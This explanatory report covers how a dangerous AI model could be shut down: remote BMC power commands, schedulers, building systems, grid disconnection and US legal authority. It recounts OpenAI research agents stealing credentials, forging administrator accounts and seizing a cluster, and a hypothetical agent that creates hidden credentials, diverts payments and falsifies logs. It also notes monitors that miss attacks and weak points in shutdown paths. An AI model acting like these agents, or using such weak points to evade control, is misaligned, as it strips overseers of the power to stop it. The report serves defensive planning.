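On March 1, 2026, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, what AWS at first called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power and its generators, according to the AWS statement in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. AWS did not say which switches the firefighters used or how long they took. Hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

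So the people who could order this shutdown worked for neither AWS nor its customers. A fire service can take control of a building's power from the owner in response to a fire, and keep it until the building is safe. No comparable service has the authority to take control of a data center's power in response to what a model is doing.

AWS later confirmed that Iranian drones had struck two of its UAE facilities and damaged a third in Bahrain. Kalia and Soni of Reuters reported that the authorities eventually cut power to two clusters of data centers in the UAE. AWS's statements are clear about the fire department's role only at the first cluster. They mention a "localized power issue" at the second, about 18 hours later.

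AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers with their own power and network. The UAE region has three. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) collects updates from an outage in which two of them failed. After the first zone lost power, AWS's main storage service kept working normally, because AWS built it to survive the loss of one zone. When the second zone failed, the storage service began to fail too, and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region.

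Servers already running in the third zone kept working, though services that depended on the other two zones had some faults. A model with copies in all three zones would probably have continued to answer users from the third, even after drone strikes, a fire and a complete power cut at one of the sites.

Customers also rushed to move their work. Webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026) reports that AWS warned of longer waits for servers in the healthy zones because of high demand. A developer whose chips lost power would face the same competition for replacements, which might delay a model's return more than the outage itself.

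According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS announced in September 2026 that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. If a model's weights had been stored only in that UAE zone, the strikes might have deleted the model, which an EPO cannot do. A single backup in another region would have saved it.

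## Remote management of servers and buildings

When Microsoft's data halls in Sydney overheated in 2023, the on-site team switched off servers remotely. Staff at large data centers do most of their work on servers this way. Anyone trying to stop a model would probably start with a remote command, because one person at a desk can reach thousands of machines in minutes. The command has to pass through networks, sign-in systems and firmware (the software built into hardware). Any of these can fail, and a capable model might have gained control of one.

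### From one credential to a whole building

The table lists the main remote routes, starting with the narrowest.

| Remote action | What it stops | Who usually holds the credential | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a credential | An agent's access to one service | Developer's security staff or the owner of the service | Another valid credential |
| End a job in the scheduler | The model's software on certain servers | Developer's engineers | An automatic restart |
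| Drain a cluster | All work on a group of servers | Developer or cloud operator | Transfer of the work to another cluster |
| Power off servers through their management controllers | One server or thousands | Owner of the servers | A power-on command |
| Switch off rack power units | An outlet or a rack | Tenant or landlord, depending on the contract | A switch-on command |
| Command building systems | Cooling or power for a hall | Site owner or landlord | Automatic controls or control-room staff |

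Revoking a credential, such as a password or access token, leaves the model running but keeps an agent out of an email account or a code repository. MuleSoft's kill switch product also blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the company told Axios that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But staff can only revoke credentials they know about. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, and later used a stolen signing key to forge administrator credentials. Revoking one forged credential would have achieved little as long as the agents could forge another.

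Ending a job in the scheduler stops the model itself, but only if the engineer changes the right setting. The Kubernetes scheduler keeps a target number of replicas running, such as 40, and replaces any that disappear, including those an engineer kills. The engineer has to set the target to zero and then make sure that no person or program raises it again. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of July 19 but did not block every new launch until July 20.

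Engineers drain a server before repairing it. They close it to new work, then let its current jobs finish or move them elsewhere. Draining one server therefore just moves the model, while draining the whole cluster stops it there, although the load balancer may send the model's users to another site.

Rack power units were once simple power strips. *The Threat in the Rack* (2025) describes how many are now networked computers that control the electricity in fine detail. Switching off a server's outlets also cuts power to its management controller, so nobody can turn the server back on without first restoring the outlets. Servers usually have at least two power supplies on separate circuits, so the operator has to switch off the outlets for all of them.

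Building systems are the least precise of these tools. At some sites, control room staff can open large breakers remotely. At most sites, they can turn off the cooling, which would eventually make the chips overheat and shut down. That would be a bad way to stop a model, because the model would keep running until then and the heat could damage equipment.

### Power commands that bypass the operating system

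A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board, with its own processor, memory and firmware. It runs on standby power, so it works even when the server is off or has crashed. Staff use it to switch the server on and off, see its screen, read its temperatures and update its firmware. They normally reach it over a separate management network. Engineers call this out-of-band management because the commands don't travel through the server's operating system.

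Most BMCs accept commands through one or both of two standards, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) and Redfish. Intel led the development of IPMI, which dates from 1998. IPMI has three levels of access: a "user" can only read the sensors, an "operator" can also switch the power, and an "administrator" can change the controller's settings. Redfish is newer and comes from an industry group called DMTF. It uses the same kind of web requests as ordinary internet software, which makes it easier to automate. ISO/IEC (2022) published part of Redfish as an international standard.

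Redfish offers several ways to turn off a server. Lenovo's *POST*, a page of instructions for programmers, lists seven power commands, including "GracefulShutdown" and "ForceOff". A graceful shutdown has the same effect as a short press of the server's power button. The operating system closes its programs, saves its files and turns the machine off. A forced shutdown immediately cuts power to the main processors, which erases everything in their memory.

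A graceful shutdown is better for the logs but needs the operating system to carry it out. Lenovo warns that a server may respond to the command by doing something else or nothing at all, depending on how the owner has configured the power button. An agent that had taken over the operating system could change that setting. A sensible procedure would be to send the graceful command, wait a minute or two, and force off every server still running.

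A script can repeat a command for every server on a list. Dell's *redfish_manager_reset (Resource)* gives an example that restarts all the BMCs in a rack. The servers keep running, but operators can write a similar script to cut power to them.

Four technicians would need more than three hours to disconnect the 770 racks in the earlier 100-megawatt example by hand. Suppose instead that each rack holds 18 servers, as Nvidia's 72-GPU racks do, and that a script contacts 500 controllers at a time and spends ten seconds on each group:

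770 racks × 18 servers = 13,860 servers

13,860 servers ÷ 500 ≈ 28 groups

28 groups × 10 seconds ≈ 4 minutes 40 seconds

That is faster than opening the forty large breakers, and the operator can leave other customers' servers on. This assumes every controller responds. If 1% didn't, about 139 servers with 556 GPUs would still be running, which could be enough to hold several copies of a frontier model. Someone would have to unplug those servers in person.

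The cloud provider normally controls the BMCs on rented servers, and the tenant normally controls those in a colocation hall. Software faults can give other people access. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud operators use to set up physical servers. Someone with permission only to install software on a server could send commands to its BMC.

### What a remote command depends on

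The management network is not always separate from the main network. According to Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, many servers ship with one physical network port that the BMC and the operating system share. If the network behind that port fails, the operator loses remote access to both. Facebook did have a separate management network in 2021, but it went down along with the main one.

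Operators also have to prove who they are. On June 12, 2025, the system that checks permissions and usage limits for Google Cloud crashed in many regions, and customers' commands failed around the world. Google said that virtual machines already running were not affected. A customer who needed to shut down a dangerous agent that morning could have found that the shutdown command failed while the agent kept running.

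Automation can undo a shutdown. Besides the scheduler, many companies run programs that look for servers that are down and turn them back on, since a server that is down has usually failed. An operator who powers off a cluster without suspending these programs may have to power it off again. Different teams often maintain the programs, and the person who cuts the power may not know about all of them.

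The script also needs an accurate list of servers. A faster script would not have stopped the leftover version of OpenAI's model that staff found on July 29, because nobody had put that version on the list.

### The AMI flaw and its successors

An intruder who exploits weak firmware could switch off servers that should be running, or keep control of servers that their owner is trying to switch off.

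In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware from the company AMI. The flaw let an attacker get past the login remotely and take full control of the BMC. Eclypsium gives its severity as 10 out of 10 and names AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use the firmware. AMI released a fix, but as SecurityWeek explained, each server maker then had to pass it on to its customers.

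On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA (2025) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix it and urged everyone else to do the same. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the agencies had until July 16 and had to stop using the product if no fix was available. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium also warned that an attacker could force thousands of servers to restart repeatedly, and that only physical intervention could stop this. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in emphasizing the worst case, but its warning implies that a site needs people who can unplug the servers.

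Researchers found more serious BMC flaws in 2026:

- *Cisco, April:* A login flaw in the company's server controller scored 9.8 out of 10, according to CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco Products* (2026). NCSC Ireland advised owners to install the update with the highest priority. The flaw was not on the US list of exploited vulnerabilities at that point.
- *Supermicro, June:* The AI cloud company CoreWeave found a flaw that scored 7.2. An attacker would already need administrator rights to use it, according to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*.
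- *Eight vendors, August:* HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 vulnerabilities in products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and others. Most had no fix yet, Kerner reported.
- *OpenBMC, September:* runZero published details of critical flaws in this open-source BMC firmware, as described by todb (2026), in *Lights Out*.

TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that one of Moore's scans found 86,000 BMCs reachable from the public internet, 54% of which had at least one of the flaws. Of more than 120,000 BMCs inside corporate networks, 29% had at least one critical flaw. These scans covered servers of every kind, and the companies that run frontier models may well protect theirs better. However, Moore found that anyone could log in without a password to some controllers on machines with a million dollars'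 worth of GPUs.

The usual advice is to keep BMCs off the public internet, put them on their own network, replace default passwords and install updates promptly. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) adds that companies should decide who is responsible for BMC security, because it often falls between the infrastructure and security teams. In an emergency, these precautions could conflict with a shutdown. If staff suspected that an agent had reached the management network, they might want to disconnect that network, but they would then lose their fastest way to turn off the servers.

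Power and cooling equipment has similar weaknesses. SC Media's *New research reveals physical system vulnerabilities in data centers* describes flaws that the security company Claroty found in the network cards of Vertiv UPS units and in Trane cooling controllers. An attacker could use the UPS flaws to cut off servers during a power disturbance and the cooling flaws to overheat a hall. A site that planned to stop a model through its building systems would rely on the same kind of equipment.

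### AI systems that help run data centers

Google began letting an AI system adjust the cooling in several of its data centers in 2018, within limits set by its engineers, who could take back control at any time. More recent products help manage computing systems. In May 2025 Microsoft previewed Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud services, including Kubernetes clusters, and can carry out repairs, normally after a person approves them. That December Amazon previewed AWS DevOps Agent, which traces the cause of an outage and recommends a fix.

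OpenAI uses some of its models to guard others. A monitor reads agents' reasoning, and the coding tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission. Early tests after the Hugging Face breach indicated that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI is also building tools that use its models to regularly test the security of its research systems.

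Such tools could speed up a shutdown by finding which racks a model is using or which automatic restarts staff need to suspend. They could also hinder one, since a program built to restore service would probably classify 13,860 powered-off servers as an outage and recommend turning them on again. And if the assistant runs on the model that staff are trying to stop, the assistant will stop too, perhaps halfway through the shutdown. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem when the best commercial models refused to process its attack logs.

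### When the model can reach its own off switch

Staff can check a shutdown plan by tracing the command from the person who gives it to the machine that loses power, and asking at each step whether the model, or an agent running on it, could change or block the command. The check should cover the sign-in system, the scheduler, the management network and the monitoring tools. It should also cover the baseboard management controller (BMC), because a server can usually communicate with its own BMC, and an agent that took over the server might be able to reach it.

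OpenAI's agents got a long way along this path on July 19, 2026. The company's technical report gives these times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alarm about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a server in a Kubernetes cluster |
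| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory, the internal software service |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. They gained most of this access in the more than five and a half hours between the alarm and the first stop. An agent with that access could perhaps have restarted its own jobs or interfered with the commands to end them.

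Nothing in the timeline suggests that the agents tried to prevent the shutdown. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the programs that graded their tasks. The cluster ran the virtual machines that executed the agents' code, but the model itself may have been running on other servers, in which case staff could still have cut it off there. The incident is therefore weak evidence that models will resist being stopped, but good evidence that they can reach the controls while pursuing something else.

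OpenAI's new security design assumes that an intruder may take over a server or even a whole cluster. It adds separate layers of network controls that a compromised program should not be able to change. By the same principle, shutdown commands should come from systems that the model's own servers have no permission to alter.

### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI says it is building monitoring with different levels of response, "with the end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." As of August 2026, people still made the decision to shut down. The monitor pages them at any hour about the most severe alerts, and the 30-minute rule for pausing the activity then applies.

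OpenAI was developing two intermediate steps. One would end an evaluation automatically if the people on call didn't answer a page within a short time. This would fix a common weakness of on-call systems, which is that nothing happens if the responder is asleep. The other would let responders stop evaluations across the whole company by type of work, type of agent or task, without finding each run separately. OpenAI also said it would write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

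The July attack shows why the company wants more speed. On July 11 the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 4:35 a.m., and by 5:04, 29 minutes later, they had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board. A responder who used the full half hour to investigate would have paused them just after the theft. OpenAI's target for sending the notification is also 30 minutes from when the monitor finds a problem, so the agents could have an hour even if everyone met their targets.

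An automatic shutdown can only respond to what the monitor detects. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitor caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 of them every time. An automatic shutdown would not have responded to those 20 attacks, and staff who trusted it might have paid less attention.

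False alarms matter more when each stop shuts down more. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent jobs a day, each on 1,000 chips for an hour, and the monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand. If each of those ten mistaken stops wastes the full hour on all 1,000 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, the total cost is $30,000 a day, which a large developer could easily afford. But shutting down a public service ten times a day would be intolerable. OpenAI has sensibly started with internal evaluations, where a mistaken stop mostly wastes time.

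An automatic system also needs credentials that can stop everything it covers, which makes it a target. The agents stole credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, which is a reason to let the system stop work but not let it start work, erase logs or change its own rules.

### An independent manual path

The case for keeping a manual path is that staff can open a breaker without relying on a password or firmware. A model may bypass every program between an engineer and a server, but it can't run on chips without electricity. The case is strongest for the most capable models, because the designers of software controls may have underestimated what those models can do. It also applies to ordinary failures that no AI caused, such as Google's broken permission checks.

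The objections to disconnecting racks by hand are cost and delay. A site would have to keep trained people on every shift for an event that may never happen, and the agents in July did a lot of damage in less time than four technicians would need to disconnect 770 racks. Most dangerous incidents will probably be more like that one than like a model taking over the whole management network. In those cases, a fast remote shutdown is more useful than a slow but certain one. Chips that stop working without a renewed license have been proposed as a way to make a shutdown both fast and certain.

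A developer can have both remote and manual ways to shut down servers, as long as the two don't share weak points. The manual method needs printed lists of racks and breakers, phones that work without the company's network, and a way to confirm an order when the sign-in system is down. The lists need to be printed because staff can't rely on a breaker list stored on a server in the hall they are trying to shut down.

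The building's power meters can also help to check a remote shutdown. A compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) might show that a server is off when it is still running, but the meters on the hall's supply are separate from the BMCs. If the BMCs show all 770 racks off and the hall is still drawing 60 megawatts, someone needs to go in and open the breakers.

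## What grid dispatchers can cut

A grid dispatcher can cut off a data center's grid power without entering the building or logging in to its computers. But companies design the sites that run frontier models to keep working without grid power.

### Megawatts at a connection point

Dispatchers work either for regional grid operators, such as ERCOT in Texas and PJM in thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, or for local utilities, which own most of the lines and breakers.

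A dispatcher's screen shows a data center as a point where a power line meets the customer's substation. The dispatcher can see how many megawatts flow through that point, the voltage, and whether the breakers are open or closed. The megawatt reading is the total for the chips, pumps and lights of every tenant on the site. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026), grid operators lack assured ways to see, control or check how such large loads behave.

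A dispatcher who needs to reduce demand has three main options:

- *Request curtailment.* The dispatcher asks customers to use less electricity. Some have agreed to do so in return for payment or a lower price, and they choose what to switch off.
- *Order load shed.* In a severe shortage, the regional operator tells each utility how many megawatts to drop. The utilities then disconnect groups of customers, often in rotation, and try to spare hospitals and other essential services.
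- *Open a breaker through the utility.* The utility's control room disconnects one customer. A large data center usually has at least two supply lines, so the utility has to open the breakers on all of them.

Dispatchers disconnect customers because of shortages, overloaded lines, faults and dangers to repair crews. They lack both the information and the instructions to disconnect a customer over what its software is doing. Opening the breakers takes seconds after the decision, but completing a cut can take most of an hour even when nobody disputes the order, as in the Strasbourg fire.

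### Reducing load without stopping a model

A curtailment request specifies an amount of power, and a data center can meet it without stopping any particular model. In May 2025 the startup Emerald AI tested this in Phoenix, Arizona, with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, Salt River Project. During a period of high demand, its software cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours.

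The software sorted jobs by how much delay their users could accept. It slowed or paused the flexible ones, such as some training jobs, and protected the rest. The trial was part of DCFlex, a program that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, runs. According to EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2026), the program aims to explore how flexible data centers can support the grid.

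A dispatcher who used such a signal against a dangerous model would get the 25% reduction but might not stop the model, because a model that answers paying customers is among the last things an operator would want to pause. In the earlier 100-megawatt example, that reduction would leave enough power for about 577 of the 770 racks, and one rack can hold several copies of a frontier model. The dispatcher can't choose which model to pause, though the people who run the scheduling software could use it to do so.

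### Texas Senate Bill 6

In Texas, Senate Bill 6 (SB 6) gives grid dispatchers firmer control over data centers than voluntary requests do. The law took effect in June 2025 and covers "large loads", meaning customers that use at least 75 megawatts.

| Large load | Rule |
|---|---|
| Connects after December 31, 2025 | Before connection, there must be a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for cutting the load when ERCOT orders load shed |
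| Has backup generators | After reasonable notice, ERCOT can have the utility require the customer to run them or use less power during a shortage |
| Shares a connection with an existing power plant | The customer must be able to cut its load completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without payment |

Some news reports called the load-shedding equipment a "kill switch". It could be as simple as a breaker that the utility can open from its control room.

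The Public Utility Commission of Texas applied the 30-minute rule to two AI data centers in 2026, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Both share a grid connection with a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. In April the commission ordered the first site, which uses 265 megawatts, to be ready to cut its entire load. In July it imposed the same duty on the second, a planned 260-megawatt site that the developer Crusoe began in partnership with Google.

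The companies objected that the two sites would have to give up 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm can produce. The commission replied that if only one site shut down, the other would use all the wind farm's electricity, leaving none for the grid. Crusoe also argued that stopping within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection, though it told ERCOT to give 60 minutes' warning when practicable. If regulators will make companies bear that risk to protect the grid, the risk alone is a weak argument against shutting down a dangerous model.

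SB 6 responds to electrical emergencies, so ERCOT couldn't honestly use it to stop a model that was attacking hospitals. Its 75-megawatt threshold also leaves out many places where a model could run, such as a small data center with twenty AI racks, which use about 2.6 megawatts.

Disconnection from the grid also doesn't require a company to leave its servers off. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule, which is meant to free up electricity, could encourage companies to install long-lasting batteries or build sites that are fully separate from the grid. Dispatchers would then be unable to switch off those data centers.

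### When 1,500 megawatts left the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, reviewed an event in which Virginia data centers disconnected themselves. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds.

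Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but many data centers had controls that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the servers to backup power until someone switched them back by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid at once. C3 News Mag's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* puts the number of data centers involved at 60.

The grid then had more generation than it needed. Its frequency rose slightly, from 60 hertz to about 60.05. Voltages rose above their normal range, so operators had to switch off equipment that helps keep voltage up. In a worse case, high voltage or frequency could damage customers' equipment or make power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which could turn the surplus into a shortage and cause blackouts.

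*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (Zheng, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of transfer at a 100-megawatt data center. If the grid voltage falls below 70% of normal for 20 milliseconds, the UPS disconnects from the grid and its batteries supply the servers. The site's demand on the grid drops from about 100 megawatts to almost zero, while the servers run as before. A dispatcher who opened the breakers to stop a model would see the same drop in demand, which would not prove that the chips had stopped.

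A larger loss followed in 2026, when more than 3,000 megawatts of data center demand disappeared in Virginia (Owens, 2026, *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*). Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon on how data centers respond to such disturbances. According to Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency*, NERC has issued its highest level of alert on the problem, requiring grid companies to act.

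Such rules may not apply to existing data centers. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, first planned to apply new standards to some existing data centers. A month later it decided to apply the full standards only to new data centers, which would exempt up to 30,000 megawatts, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports.

Despite these events, disconnecting one data center may be safe enough to try. OpenAI's campus in Abilene is planned to use 1,200 megawatts, less demand than Virginia's grid lost in 2024 without a blackout. Dispatchers who expected the loss could reduce generation at the same time, or disconnect the site in stages. The danger is much greater if an order covers many sites at once, or if the grid is small or already under strain. ERCOT, whose grid is much smaller than the one that serves Virginia, has estimated that it can safely lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand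 at once.

### How long a site can run without the grid

Backup systems take over in sequence. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* describes energy storage inside the servers that responds within milliseconds and UPS units that respond in under a second. Diesel generators usually start within a minute, well before the batteries run out.

After that, the limit is fuel. In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, and the data centers it served used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. The following example shows how much diesel a large site would need, assuming that:

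- the whole site draws 100 megawatts, cooling included
- its generators can carry all of that and burn 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour
- a tanker truck holds 30,000 liters

100,000 kilowatts × 0.27 liters = 27,000 liters an hour

27,000 liters × 48 hours ≈ 1.3 million liters

1.3 million liters ÷ 30,000 liters ≈ 43 truckloads

A site without that much in its tanks would need a truck about every 67 minutes. Police could stop the trucks, so a government that controlled the roads could eventually shut down the site if it was running at full load.

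The operator could make the fuel last far longer by switching off everything except the dangerous model. Suppose that it runs on 20 racks of 130 kilowatts each, and that cooling and other equipment add 30%:

20 racks × 130 kilowatts × 1.3 = 3,380 kilowatts

3,380 kilowatts × 0.27 liters ≈ 913 liters an hour

1.3 million liters ÷ 913 liters an hour ≈ 1,420 hours, or 59 days

The same two-day supply would keep those racks running for about two months. This assumes the site can turn off most of its generators, since a large generator wastes fuel at low load. Waiting for the fuel to run out is therefore a poor way to stop a model if the operator is determined to keep it running or an agent has taken over the site's controls. An operator willing to stop the model can do so without waiting.

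A site with its own power plant may not depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge, which analyzes infrastructure risk, was tracking 12 projects, totaling about 10,600 megawatts, that would rely mainly on on-site power. Dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of Colossus (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115,000 megawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers, according to figures cited in Haq's *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation* (2026). Developers won't build all of these plants, but a grid dispatcher would have no breaker to open at those that are built.

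Cutting off the gas might not shut down a data center either. In July 2026, the turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia were out of service for 24 hours, and the site ran on its diesel generators.

### *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*

In their Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues examine how US authorities could cut the power to a dangerous model that nobody else has stopped. They follow RAND in defining loss of control as a failure of human oversight that could have catastrophic consequences. They exclude misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases officials can order an owner to act. They consider only US authority over the sites where models run.

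For each rung of their six-step ladder, they explain what could go wrong.

| Rung | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Detection by the developer or deployer | The model hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Voluntary network cutoff and revoked credentials | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| Model shutdown by the developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
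| Facility shutdown by the data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Forced network disconnection | Many companies have to act, a single missed connection is enough for the agent, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Disconnection from the grid | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

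Officials would need the last rung only if the others had failed. The developer might refuse to act or be unable to, the agent might have turned the developer's own systems against it, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. These failures look unlikely to coincide by chance, but Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable model could cause all of them, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or sending them false monitoring data.

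Their scenario of a firm's hacking agent in a leased colocation hall shows how this might happen without an extraordinarily powerful model. Over several weeks, the agent creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out. The logs are falsified, so the firm notices none of this.

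Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous agent, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a disaster that threatened civilization. In this scenario the agent is doing serious harm from a building that investigators could identify, and officials would still be expected to follow the law.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding the machines that run the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection. According to the paper, cutting the power also probably won't work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

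Its main conclusion is that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that a court order might take so long that the agent could copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a model and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

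In the colocation scenario, a grid cut would be a strange choice unless the landlord refused to help, because the landlord can open the breaker that feeds the firm's cage. The utility can only disconnect the whole building, which would put every tenant on backup power and leave the agent running.

### What the Federal Power Act allows

The Federal Power Act contains two emergency powers that officials might try to use. The better known, section 202(c), allows the Secretary of Energy to act in wartime, or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". The Secretary can issue an order without notice or a hearing, so it could come quickly.

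Such an order can require temporary connections between facilities, as well as the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, but the section does not mention disconnecting a customer. A government lawyer could argue that "other causes" include a dangerous AI system and that an order to deliver electricity elsewhere implies taking it from the data center, but this would stretch a law meant to keep electricity flowing.

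The Department of Energy has already used its emergency authority to move data centers off the grid. Luke and Harrison (2026) write that before a winter order from Energy Secretary Chris Wright, it was hard to know whether data centers would use less grid power in an emergency. In the summer, the department let grid operators move data centers onto their own generators during heat waves. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorizations for PJM since May, and the department issued another for the Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an October order allowed the same for "large-load customers".

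These orders fit section 202(c) fairly well, since running a backup generator is a form of generation. They show that the government can take a data center off the grid quickly when electricity is short. But they assume that the servers will stay on, so they are weak support for an order to switch the servers off.

The government has also stretched the section before. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how the Trump administration used powers designed for war and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration willing to do that might also try to use those powers against a dangerous model. A utility would probably obey first and argue in court later, so the order would work even if a judge eventually found it unlawful.

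Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is a closer fit if the model is attacking the grid itself. The president must first declare in writing a "grid security emergency", which includes a malicious electronic attack that threatens equipment essential to the grid. The Secretary can then order grid companies and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time.

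In the Brown scenario the agent has broken into utilities, so the president could arguably make this declaration. The section would not apply if the agent had attacked only hospitals. Lawyers might dispute whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack the grid can commit a "malicious act". The measures would also have to protect the grid or restore its reliability.

The states have more authority over the supply to a particular customer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, has stressed that it cannot regulate retail sales, according to JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*. State-approved terms usually let a utility disconnect a customer for unpaid bills, unsafe wiring or interference with other customers' supply, but running a dangerous model is not one of these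 grounds. Some governors might be able to use general emergency powers, but those powers differ from state to state and this would be a new use of them.

The Brown paper's legal conclusion therefore holds for most dangerous models, including one that attacks hospitals from a rented rack. It is somewhat too strong for a model that threatens the grid, because section 215A could give federal officials a lawful and fairly fast way to act. In both cases, the order would cut off only the grid supply unless it also covered the generators.

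### Energy regulation as a lever

Electricity rules may be more useful before a data center opens than during an emergency. A model's weights can be copied in minutes, but a site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs land and transformers, is hard to hide and can't be moved. Its owner also needs power from the utility and several permits from regulators, which gives both a chance to set conditions.

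Regulators could require a data center's owner to state who will run AI models there, whether the site will train or serve them, and which essential services share the building. They could also require proof that the owner can shut down the servers and the generators. Officials would then know more about where frontier models run and whom a shutdown would harm, even if they never cut the power.

Utilities have some precedent for treating customers differently according to what their computers do. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining that uses at least 50 kilowatts. A customer who requests a connection for another purpose can face different costs if the utility finds mining there within five years. But mining is easier to define than dangerous AI, and a utility would need another agency to judge what a model can do.

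Local governments have also shown interest in keeping control of the electricity supply. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve the right to reduce or temporarily shut off a data center's power in an emergency such as a heat wave. A city could extend that right to AI incidents, though it might need the utility or the state regulator to agree.

Permits can affect even a site that avoids the grid. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2,500-megawatt Oracle campus that would have its own fuel cells. Axios reported that the decision could contribute to a years-long delay. Officials have much less influence over a campus that is already running and has fuel on site.

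Stricter rules for grid customers could also push more developers toward private power plants. Haq, who leads a clean energy group, notes that developers are already proposing gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection. If the rules applied to every large data center, whatever its power source, developers could not avoid them by leaving the grid. The utility could not enforce the rules at an off-grid site, so the state would need inspectors and the legal authority to shut off the fuel.

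Federal regulators have been cautious about imposing more on data centers. FERC has told regional grid operators to consider how to accommodate large customers that can reduce their demand, according to White & Case. But Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* that in October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers carry more of the burden of electricity shortages.

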